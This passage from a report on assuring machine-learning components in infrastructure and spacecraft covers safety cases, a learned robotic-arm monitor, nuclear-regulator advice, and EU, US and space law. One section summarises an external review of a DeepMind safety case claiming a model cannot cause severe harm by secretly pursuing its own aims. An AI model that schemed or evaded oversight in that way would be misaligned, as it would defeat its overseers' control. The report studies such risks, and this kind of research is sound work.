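AMLAS takes the system requirement as given, so it offers little protection if that requirement is wrong. Its 2022 companion, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), covers the whole autonomous system. Engineers define where and how the system will operate, look for hazardous scenarios, and set out a concept of safe operation. They then carry the resulting safety requirements through the design, deal with hazardous failures, plan for the system leaving its intended conditions, and verify the result. For the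 docking craft, they would ask whether it should approach at 0.9 metres per second at all, and what it should do if the station starts to rotate. They would apply AMLAS to the camera network within that larger safety case.

Both methods organise evidence but do not specify how much is enough. A team could complete every stage with a model that is unfit to fly, provided the safety case honestly recorded the shortfall.

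Verification is especially hard in space. York's programme on assuring autonomy supported ACTIONS, a satellite project led by the company Craft Prospect. Ireland explains in *Improving the utilisation of satellites for data capture* that nobody can test a space system in a fully representative environment before launch. Training images are also scarce, particularly for a specific instrument and the features it has to recognise. Small onboard computers limit a network's speed and accuracy.

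Testing the network on stored pictures alone would not show how its performance affects the mission, so the project team runs it on representative flight hardware connected to a simulation of the orbit, the spacecraft's motion and the view through its instrument. Ireland points out that errors can endanger the satellite, its data and, in some applications, people on the ground. A satellite that looks for wildfires, for instance, could put lives at risk by missing one.

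Ireland expects that sufficiently faithful simulations will allow full tests of such systems, including robots in the deep sea and at nuclear sites. He describes the approach but reports no results. It is hard to know when a simulation is faithful enough, as InnoCube's reaction-wheel problems showed.

### A learned monitor for a robotic arm

*AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025), written for a 2026 symposium, describes a safety case for a learned system that monitors a robotic arm used in human spaceflight. The work is a joint project of MDA Space, which builds space robots, and the safety firm Critical Systems Labs. Slides by Gasperski and colleagues from the same project show the structure of the argument.

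The safety case must show that this ground-based monitor, which works alongside fixed rules and human review, makes the system safer. Two branches support this top claim, "bounded actions" and "net reduction in safety risk". The bound on the monitor's actions is fairly easy to understand, since its results go to a display and the operators still decide what the arm does.

The argument that the monitor reduces net risk has two cases, one in which an anomaly is present and one in which it is absent. If an anomaly is present and the monitor misses it, the operators still have the rules and their own review. They are no worse off only if they examine the telemetry as carefully as they did before they had the monitor.

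Operator complacency is therefore a defeater in the safety case, and the engineers have to answer it before they can claim a reduction in risk. Casey and colleagues also consider the opposite reaction, in which operators ignore real alarms because false ones are frequent. The slides include a training manual as evidence but mark the rebuttal of a human-factors defeater as unfinished. A manual would be a weak answer on its own, because training in Skitka's experiment did not reduce the number of events people missed.

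For performance, the team wants evidence that the monitor detects nearly all anomalies and raises few false alarms. One of its methods is metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that should affect the answer predictably. For example, if the monitor correctly classifies some telemetry as normal, it should still do so when the recording is shifted by one second. Adding slight noise to one signal (standard deviation 0.25) should not cause an alarm, but strong noise (standard deviation 1) should. Engineers can test thousands of variations this way without working out the right answer to each one from scratch.

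The team identified 15 such relations and published preliminary results for five of them. On each of the five, the best models failed 30 of 150 tests, or 20%. A monitor that changes its output because a recording starts a second later has probably learned something other than the arm's physical condition. The identical counts may have a single cause, such as one bad model in the group, but the slides don't separate the results by model.

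The other method, combinatorial testing, looks for failures that occur only when particular input values coincide. Three on-off inputs have eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests cover every pair of values. For conventional software, Gasperski and colleagues cite research finding that combinations of up to six inputs expose about 99% of defects. It is still unknown whether this holds for learned models. The table gives the team's preliminary averages. Sensitivity is the share of anomalies detected, and specificity is the share of normal cases that cause no alarm.

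| Inputs varied together | Test cases | Passed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 441 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 1,384 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 3,970 | 96.6% | 96.7% | 50% |

The low specificity mostly reflects how few normal cases the tests contained. In the first row, specificity is 0% although every test passed, which is possible only if there were no normal cases. In the last row, the averages imply about 15 or fewer normal cases among 3,970. The results are therefore encouraging about detection but provide almost no evidence about false alarms. The safety case needs that evidence to answer the defeater about operators who stop paying attention.

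Casey and colleagues conclude that defeaters are an effective guide to evaluating a new technology, and that the approach could also suit medical devices, critical infrastructure and plant automation. They develop the argument alongside the monitor, so a defeater can still lead to a change in the design. Their conclusion is about the method, and to show that the monitor makes the arm safer, they would also need to compare operators working with and without it.

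### The nuclear regulator's research report

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) contracted Adelard, a safety consultancy that is part of NCC Group, to write the Adelard report cited in the previous section. Adelard issued the final version on 4 March 2026, with the individual authors' names removed. ONR lists the report and a companion document on its *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page. Adelard describes both as research reports, so the report is advice to the regulator, not rules for nuclear operators.

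ONR has published its own views in *Regulatory sandboxing accelerating safe and secure deployment of artificial intelligence*. In a regulatory sandbox, companies and regulators work together on possible uses of a technology. ONR (2026) concluded from the exercise that operators can safely pursue a wider range of AI uses within the existing framework.

Adelard is more cautious, partly because it is often unclear what counts as a failure. Conventional software fails when it departs from its specification, but developers tend to use AI where nobody can write a complete specification, so an odd output may be an error or a good solution that nobody expected. The report therefore borrows the medical term "pathology" for an unwanted behaviour, which has causes in the data, algorithm or software and may produce symptoms that an operator can observe. Examples include hallucinations, confirmation bias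 and data drift.

| Problem | Example or cause | How Adelard would handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A language model gives a plausible but wrong answer | Assume it will happen, and design the wider system to detect and correct it |
| Data drift | A sensor degrades or the plant operates differently | Watch for trends; train on more varied data, at some cost in accuracy |
| Reliance on the wrong feature | A medical model learns to recognise a hospital's name on X-rays instead of the disease | Justify the choice of data; add controlled noise during training |
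| Misplaced trust | Users assume that a fluent system understands the plant | Mark AI-generated content; train users in what the system can't do |

The list is incomplete, and Adelard recommends research to extend it. Some pathologies have no visible symptoms. For example, a wrong but believable summary of a maintenance record looks the same as a correct one, so the designer can't rely on the reader to notice the error.

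The report asks designers to first decide what belongs to the system, including its users and suppliers. They should then model it from several viewpoints, such as the flow of data and the tasks people perform, and work through each model with prompts like "more", "less" and "other". For a learned leak detector, "less" might lead designers to ask what happens if it reports a leak as smaller than it is. Afterwards, they decide which risks to accept and when to repeat the analysis.

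A safety case can make one of three claims about each hazard. The first is that the system can tolerate any error by the AI, for example because every pump setting it can choose is safe. The second is that a monitor or a person will stop the error from causing harm. The third is that the AI prevents more harm than it causes, and that the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", the usual legal test in Britain.

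A safety case claiming that a learned robot reduces workers' radiation exposure has to include the dose they receive when retrieving it. Suppose the robot replaces a worker who would receive 1 unit of radiation on each inspection, and that retrieving a stuck robot exposes a worker to 10 units. If the robot gets stuck once in 20 inspections, the average dose per inspection falls to 0.5 units. If it gets stuck once in five, the average rises to 2 units, and the plant would do better to send the worker.

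British nuclear safety cases for software normally have two parts: evidence that engineers developed it well, and an independent assessment of the finished product. In a report, Adelard finds both weaker for AI. Good development practice is still changing quickly, and following it does not prevent faults in the way it does for ordinary code. Independent assessors can often do little more than test the model's outputs. Adelard concludes that an AI component can't currently be shown to be as reliable as conventional software, so the safety case has to rest mainly on the system around it. The companion document, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), therefore sets out deployment in stages, starting with systems that pose minimal safety risk.

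### Trusting the model or the system around it

Bloomfield and Rushby reach much the same conclusion from their experience with aircraft and nuclear plants. In their 2025 analysis, they write that AI assurance may address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques for the right ones, or fail to explain its claims to the public and others who depend on them.

They argue that teams choose the wrong risks partly because they look at too small a system. A component's safety depends on its surroundings, so American regulators certify whole aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself. A team that examines only the model may overlook how its updates reach thousands of sites. It may also focus on spectacular dangers and neglect small errors that become intolerable when repeated on a vast scale.

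Engineers building a critical system usually describe its surroundings, identify hazards, derive safety requirements, specify a design that meets them, and verify that the product follows the design. With a learned component, specification and verification are difficult because nobody understands in detail how it works. With a general-purpose model, even the earlier steps are difficult, since its developer may not know whether a customer will use it to draft letters or schedule power stations.

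The company and national safety frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined mostly rely on testing the model and adjusting it when it misbehaves. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to "the fox guarding the henhouse", because the safeguard is part of the model, which nobody can verify. They would put more trust in the surrounding system, using several layers of defence and simple guards that engineers can verify. A guard doesn't need a detailed model of what it protects. For example, a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity are enough to tell whether a reactor is within safe limits.

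They are less confident about using a second, differently designed model as a check. It probably makes the system safer, but engineers can't easily show by how much, so only part of the benefit counts in the safety case.

Relying on the surrounding system works best when an answer is easier to check than to produce. For example, a power-flow check can test a grid agent's switching actions. But if no conventional program can recognise a wrong answer, the guard has to be another model or a person, and the original assurance problem returns. Adelard expects this to happen often. In those cases, the sensible choice may be to leave the AI out of any function that affects safety.

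### Objections and replies

A common objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. The people who write one usually want to use or sell the system, and start from the conclusion that it is safe. An example from conventional engineering is the British Nimrod military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that work on the Nimrod's safety case had suffered from an assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades.

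Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. Besides defeaters, they recommend counter-cases, in which somebody builds the best argument that the system is unsafe. They also ask whether each piece of evidence would be just as likely if the claim were false. A year without a blackout is weak evidence for a learned grid controller if a bad controller would probably have avoided one that year too.

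*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a trial of independent challenge in which six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining a published safety case. The case argued that a Google DeepMind model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers found that it left "severe harm" undefined and did not clearly describe the system it covered. The review took about four person-months, a small effort compared with that required for a power station. But the reviewers had little contact with the developer and no access to any unpublished safety analysis. They also used Assurance 2.0, and some came from Bloomfield's university, so the trial is better evidence that outside review is useful than that Assurance 2.0 is better than rival methods.

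Critics also say that safety cases often leave confidence unquantified. A case may contain dozens of claims that each seem convincing, but small doubts about each one add up. If the top claim needs ten subclaims and engineers are 95% sure of each, they can be only about 60% sure of all ten if the doubts are independent. In the worst case, where no two subclaims would be false together, the figure is 50%. To guarantee 95% confidence in the top claim, they would need 99.5% confidence in every subclaim.

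It also matters how bad things would be if the case were wrong. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a controller fails at most once in 10 million hours, but think it might fail once in 1,000 hours if they are mistaken. The expected failure rate is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is about 100 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend estimating both quantities, but the inputs are often expert judgements. The DeepMind reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally and reported that doing so sharpened their thinking, though the outputs were not directly useful. Estimates like these can help assessors find where a safety case is weak, but they can't make up for missing evidence.

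Safety cases may also rely too heavily on human oversight. The DeepMind case assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the case offered no worked examples or data for this assumption. The reviewers cited two failures of conventional software that involved no concealment. A faulty deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 crashed about 8.5 million computers. Only the CrowdStrike failure clearly meets the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which includes losses above $1 billion, but it is enough to contradict the assumption.

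A utility's safety case would have the same weakness if it relied on a dispatcher to reject dangerous recommendations. The remedy is to treat oversight as a claim that needs its own evidence, such as the share of planted errors that dispatchers catch on a normal shift. Without it, the dispatcher may be what Adelard calls a "liability sink", someone who is there mainly to take the blame.

A safety case can contain excellent evidence about a product and none about the organisation that runs it. The losses of Lunar Trailblazer and Hitomi both involved mistakes in changing a setting, which further tests of either spacecraft beforehand would not have revealed. A fuller case would include claims about people and procedures, for example that staff can stop the system without a manager's approval and that every change to its settings gets an independent check. Such claims are harder to test than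 software, and staff may not follow even good written procedures on a busy night shift.

The organisation also has to keep the case up to date. The DeepMind reviewers want each case to state how long it remains valid and what observations would invalidate it. This is particularly important for learned components because, as Adelard notes, even changing the order of the training data can significantly alter the resulting model. If a utility retrains its controller every month but takes six weeks to revalidate it, the safety case will never describe the version in use.

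## Laws, standards and official guidance

No single law covers every learned component in critical infrastructure. Whether a company has to produce anything like a safety case depends on the country, the sector and what the component does. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is one of the most detailed general laws on AI, but it largely leaves out spacecraft.

### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The definition of "safety component", as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*, includes any component that fulfils a safety function and any whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

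The second part of that definition could apply to almost any controller on a power grid. However, an explanatory recital in the Act describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a system that monitors water pressure. On this reading, a learned pressure alarm on a water main is high-risk, but the learned controller that runs the pumps might not be, even though it could burst the main.

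According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude from the high-risk category systems with no direct protective function and systems used only for cybersecurity. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that a system can be high-risk even if a person is involved, because only its intended purpose counts. The guidelines are not legally binding, as ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* points out, so a court could disagree with them. The table applies these readings to some examples.

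| Learned system | Likely treatment under Annex III |
|---|---|
| Detector that closes a gas valve when it finds a leak | High-risk, because it directly protects people |
| System that advises a dispatcher to disconnect an overheating line | Probably high-risk, even though the dispatcher decides |
| Controller that chooses pump settings to save energy | Unclear: its failure could be dangerous, but its purpose is not protection |
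| Forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand | Probably not high-risk |
| Detector that looks only for intruders on a utility's network | Not high-risk |
| Attitude controller aboard a scientific satellite | Not high-risk, because Annex III does not list space |

The Act also treats AI safety components as high-risk in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as civil aircraft and trains. Spacecraft are not among those products either, although EU law counts space as a critical sector. A learned safety component used to manage a satellite communications network might still qualify as high-risk, because critical digital infrastructure includes public communications networks.

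Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A utility that builds a controller for its own use is therefore a provider. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, use sufficiently representative training data, document the design, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. An organisation that uses the system, called a deployer, must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months is short for a model that predicts generator failures, because a decline in its accuracy may take years to show.

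Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override an output, and stop the system in a safe state. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A stop button suits an inspection robot that uses machine learning better than a voltage controller, because a grid has no safe off state. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Research on automation bias suggests that awareness offers little protection against it.

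For infrastructure systems under Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. No outside body has to approve the system first, although authorities can demand the documents later. Providers that follow officially recognised European standards are presumed to comply. Those standards were late, which was the Commission's main argument for postponing the duties.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some duties under the European Union's AI Act. The Annex III duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, a delay of 16 months, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products, Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives a date of 2 August 2028. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly,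 so the delay also gives companies more time to install systems that may never have to comply.

The Omnibus also changes machinery law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI safety components in machinery. These requirements could affect equipment such as inspection robots.

Providers will also have to report serious incidents. In the 2024 text, these include any "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, which providers must report within two days. A blackout like the Iberian one might not meet this description, since the grid was working again the next morning. Deaths count separately, and providers must report them within ten days, but only if someone can link them to the AI system.

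### Voluntary guidance for operators

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies sets out four principles for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It creates no legal duties and doesn't require operators to submit evidence to anyone.

"Understand AI" covers risks, secure development and staff training. It contains the guidance's firmest statement, that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. CISA's reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can produce plausible but false information. The statement doesn't rule out using a language model to summarise maintenance records.

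"Consider AI Use in the OT Domain" starts with whether the operator needs AI or could use an established technology instead. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so an operator can acquire a learned component without choosing to. CISA therefore recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features and to warn customers on finding signs that the AI can give improper advice. Operators should also be able to turn these features on and off. CISA prefers designs that send data out of the control network to designs that give the AI permanent access to that network.

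Under the same principle, CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and delays. Keeping a human in the loop is impractical for the fastest tasks, such as balancing electrical load. Because CISA advises limiting such control rather than forbidding it, an operator could still give a machine-learning component a narrow range of fast actions. Following the advice strictly would mean leaving fast control to conventional automation.

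"Establish AI Governance and Assurance Frameworks" covers responsibilities, audits and testing. Operators should test the AI first on equipment built for tests, then on more realistic systems that are not in service, and only then in production. They should also set performance thresholds below which the plant goes back to a non-AI system. CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards were mostly written for office IT, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment.

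"Embed Oversight and Failsafe Practices" calls for an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. Operators should log the AI's actions under its own identity so that investigators can tell them apart from a person's. The AI should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations, and emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace it. CISA wants every process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, but it doesn't say how fast this must happen or how an operator should show that it will work. The fixed-ratio rule in the Iberian blackout showed that traditional automation isn't always a safe fallback.

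On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile, a version of its general AI risk framework adapted for critical infrastructure operators. Sheh and Stanley (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* that the profile will help operators choose risk management practices and explain their requirements to suppliers. It is meant to cover deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation.

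These aims are sensible, but they don't all measure safety. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, which makes mistakes easier to reproduce and investigate but no less likely. A deterministic network that misjudges an ice storm will repeat the mistake whenever it receives the same data. Sheh and Stanley's examples also include systems for maintaining stability with "verifiable performance guarantees", which still can't be given for most large networks.

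NIST is collecting suggestions through a group open to all sectors, according to the page for its *Concept Note*. As of November 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a draft profile, and its page on current work, *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, doesn't mention one. (The page now refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order of 29 September.) NIST is also revising the parent framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, so the profile may have to follow a new structure.

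### Functional safety standards

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, binds a company only when a law, regulator or contract refers to it. To claim one of its safety integrity levels, engineers need hardware failure calculations and evidence that they used suitable methods to develop and test the software. The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults, and does not recommend it for this purpose at levels 2 to 4. It has no procedure for showing that a neural network has learned the right behaviour.

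In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It classifies an application by how the system uses AI and by how well existing methods can assess the technology. AI that makes decisions within a safety function needs the most attention, while AI that engineers have properly isolated from that function needs the least. The technology falls into one of three classes:

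- Class I: existing functional safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: those standards are not sufficient alone, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap.
- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

The bearing model with one formula and one input might fall into Class I, because an engineer can check its output over the whole range of vibration. A large language model that decided when to shut down a turbine would probably be in Class III. The report offers only guidance, so a manufacturer can't certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440 to turn this approach into requirements. Until those requirements are in use, an assessor can accept a conventional shutdown device around a learned controller much more easily than the controller itself.

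### Nuclear plants and power grids

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper advises developers to consider how much a system decides on its own and what would happen if it failed. A system that sorts documents and one that adjusts reactor cooling would therefore need very different amounts of evidence. The paper recommends building on established nuclear safety engineering and creates no new duties.

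The binding rules for nuclear plants are in each country's regulations and licences. British operators, for example, need safety cases and must control each modification according to its safety significance. In the United States, regulation 50.59 has allowed a plant to make some changes without prior approval, as long as they don't cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or of certain malfunctions. The US regulator has been rewriting many of its rules since 2025, so the details may change.

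Operators have struggled to apply this test even to conventional software, which has no meaningful failure rate from wear. Guidance from 2018 lets them argue for some digital upgrades using the design's features, the quality of its development and its operating history. The evidence for a learned controller would be weak on all three, because its design is hard to inspect, good development practice is still changing, and no reactor has a long record of using one. The test probably doesn't apply to a document search tool because the tool doesn't change the plant.

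NERC's reliability standards for North American grids are mandatory for the owners and operators it registers, and violations in the US can bring penalties of more than a million dollars a day. The standards mostly set out what operators must achieve, whatever software they use. For example, transmission operators must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Each requirement comes with examples of acceptable evidence, such as dated logs, which auditors can check.

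Under the standard TOP-010, operators must have a monitor that warns them if their alarm software stops working, as it did unnoticed in Ohio in 2003. They must also have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind each assessment. A utility could probably meet this requirement while using a neural network to estimate power flows, because the utility sets its own quality criteria. An auditor could confirm that the procedure exists and that staff follow it without discovering that the network is wrong about rare combinations of failures.

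Small equipment often falls outside these rules. NERC generally registers only generating plants of about 20 MW or more, so a 2 MW battery would be exempt. Yet a faulty update that shut down 1,000 such batteries at once would cause a loss as large as the one that began the Iberian collapse. Local connection rules may still apply to each battery, but they rarely cover a software fault shared by many batteries.

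### Space treaties and licences

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for their countries' activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the "launching State" is liable for damage caused by a space object. This term covers any country that launches the object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch.

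Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a country claiming for damage that a space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight doesn't have to prove fault. The Soviet Union agreed to pay Canada C$3 million after the nuclear-powered satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris there in 1978. For damage to another country's spacecraft in orbit, the launching State is liable only if the damage was its fault or that of people for whom it is responsible, and the convention doesn't define fault.

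Suppose a satellite's learned model underestimates the risk of a collision, so the satellite stays on course and destroys another country's satellite. Since software is not a person, the claimant would have to identify a human mistake, such as deploying the model without testing its covariances. The operator could reply that there is no binding international standard for testing them. The operator would also own much of the evidence, including the model's training data and logs. The collision between Iridium 33 and Kosmos 2251 did not settle what counts as fault, because neither government is known to have brought a claim.

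National licences contain more specific conditions, which bind the operator directly. The FCC requires applicants for most low-orbit satellites to state whether the chance of hitting a large object during the satellite's time in orbit is below 1 in 1,000. Applicants may treat this risk as zero for any period when the satellite can manoeuvre effectively to avoid collisions. They must also certify that they will assess conjunction warnings and reduce the collision risk if necessary.

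This calculation works reasonably well for a satellite without thrusters, whose chance of a collision depends on its size, its orbit and the surrounding traffic. For a satellite that can manoeuvre, the chance also depends on its decisions, which the zero-risk assumption largely leaves out. If an overconfident model raised the true risk to 1 in 1,000 for each satellite in a fleet of 10,000, the expected number of collisions would be ten, but the application could still give the risk as zero.

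Reporting conditions can expose such a problem later. SpaceX publishes its manoeuvre counts and unsuccessful avoidance events twice a year because its licence requires it to. In October 2025, the FCC proposed replacing its satellite licensing rules, so the application requirements may change.

European space projects usually follow standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which bind a supplier when a customer includes them in a contract. In November 2024, ECSS published ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, a handbook on developing, verifying and validating machine-learning components for space systems. Its guidance is advisory, so a supplier can depart from it unless the contract says otherwise. An agency that wanted stronger evidence could require specific tests in the contract, such as tests with simulated sensor faults or flipped bits.

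The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. It would place duties, including on collision avoidance and debris, on European operators and on foreign operators that provide space services in the EU. The proposed start date is 2030, but the European Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text first. If adopted, it could fill part of the gap that the AI Act leaves for spacecraft, because its collision-avoidance duties would apply whether a satellite used a learned model or a fixed threshold.

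### Are existing safety rules enough?

Some regulators, including Britain's ONR after its sandbox exercise, argue that they can handle AI mostly with existing rules. Rules based on outcomes have a clear advantage because they apply whatever software an operator uses. A grid operator, for example, must keep voltage within limits even if it describes its controller as experimental. Regulators who know the plant are also better placed to judge a hazard than an authority that deals with AI in every industry.

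In a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, Pendleton and colleagues argue the opposite: American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks, and few guardrails exist. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

They recommend that federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies start now to apply established practices for introducing risky technology, before AI becomes so embedded that changes are too expensive or impractical. They also expect the current wave of investment to be able to cover the cost of making systems more resilient, but only for a limited time.

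The internet comparison is good evidence that late fixes are expensive, but weaker evidence about how often learned components will fail, because most of the cyber threats came from attackers rather than unintended behaviour. The lack of any well-known outage traced to a learned component also modestly favours the regulators.

The disagreement depends partly on which systems each side has in mind. Existing rules are probably adequate for a learned pump controller with a relief valve and a fixed limit on flow, because engineers already know how to assess the valve and the limit. They are much less adequate for a learned controller that regulates voltage across a region, where no simple device could prevent its worst mistakes. The operator would still have a duty to keep the grid stable, but neither the operator nor the regulator would have an accepted way to show in advance that the controller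 could do it.

The case for acting early is strongest when a utility is replacing equipment or letting manual skills lapse, because it may not be able to return to the old system later. Requiring it to keep a working fallback would cost relatively little at that stage, and regulators wouldn't need to know how often the learned component fails.

### Duties with no agreed method of proof

Several of these rules require a result that engineers can't yet demonstrate in an agreed way for a learned component.

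| Duty or claim | Source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People can oversee the system effectively | EU AI Act, Article 14 | A standard test, and a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch |
| Training data are sufficiently representative | EU AI Act, Article 10 | A way to judge whether data cover emergencies that have never happened |
| Accuracy and robustness are appropriate | EU AI Act, Article 15 | Numerical limits for each use, and agreed tests for unfamiliar conditions |
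| A learned safety function meets an integrity level | IEC 61508 | Accepted methods for finding faults in what a neural network has learned |
| A change causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of malfunction | US nuclear regulation 50.59 | A credible failure estimate for the learned component |
| The satellite can manoeuvre effectively to avoid collisions | FCC licensing rules | A required test of the decisions, including the covariances behind them |

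Regulators could fill some of these gaps. For example, they could require overseers to catch a set share of planted errors during normal shifts, or require satellite operators to compare predicted positions with later tracking and publish the results. Any threshold would be partly arbitrary, but an operator would at least know what to measure.

Other gaps need better methods. Setting a required percentage can't make a dataset representative of an unknown kind of storm, and showing that a system meets a strict numerical limit on rare failures may take more testing than anyone can do. In those cases, a rule could instead require the operator to show that the system stays safe when the learned component gives its worst possible output. Engineers can often show this for a valve or a pump. If they can't show it for a larger system, the regulator has to decide whether to accept the uncertainty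 or refuse permission.
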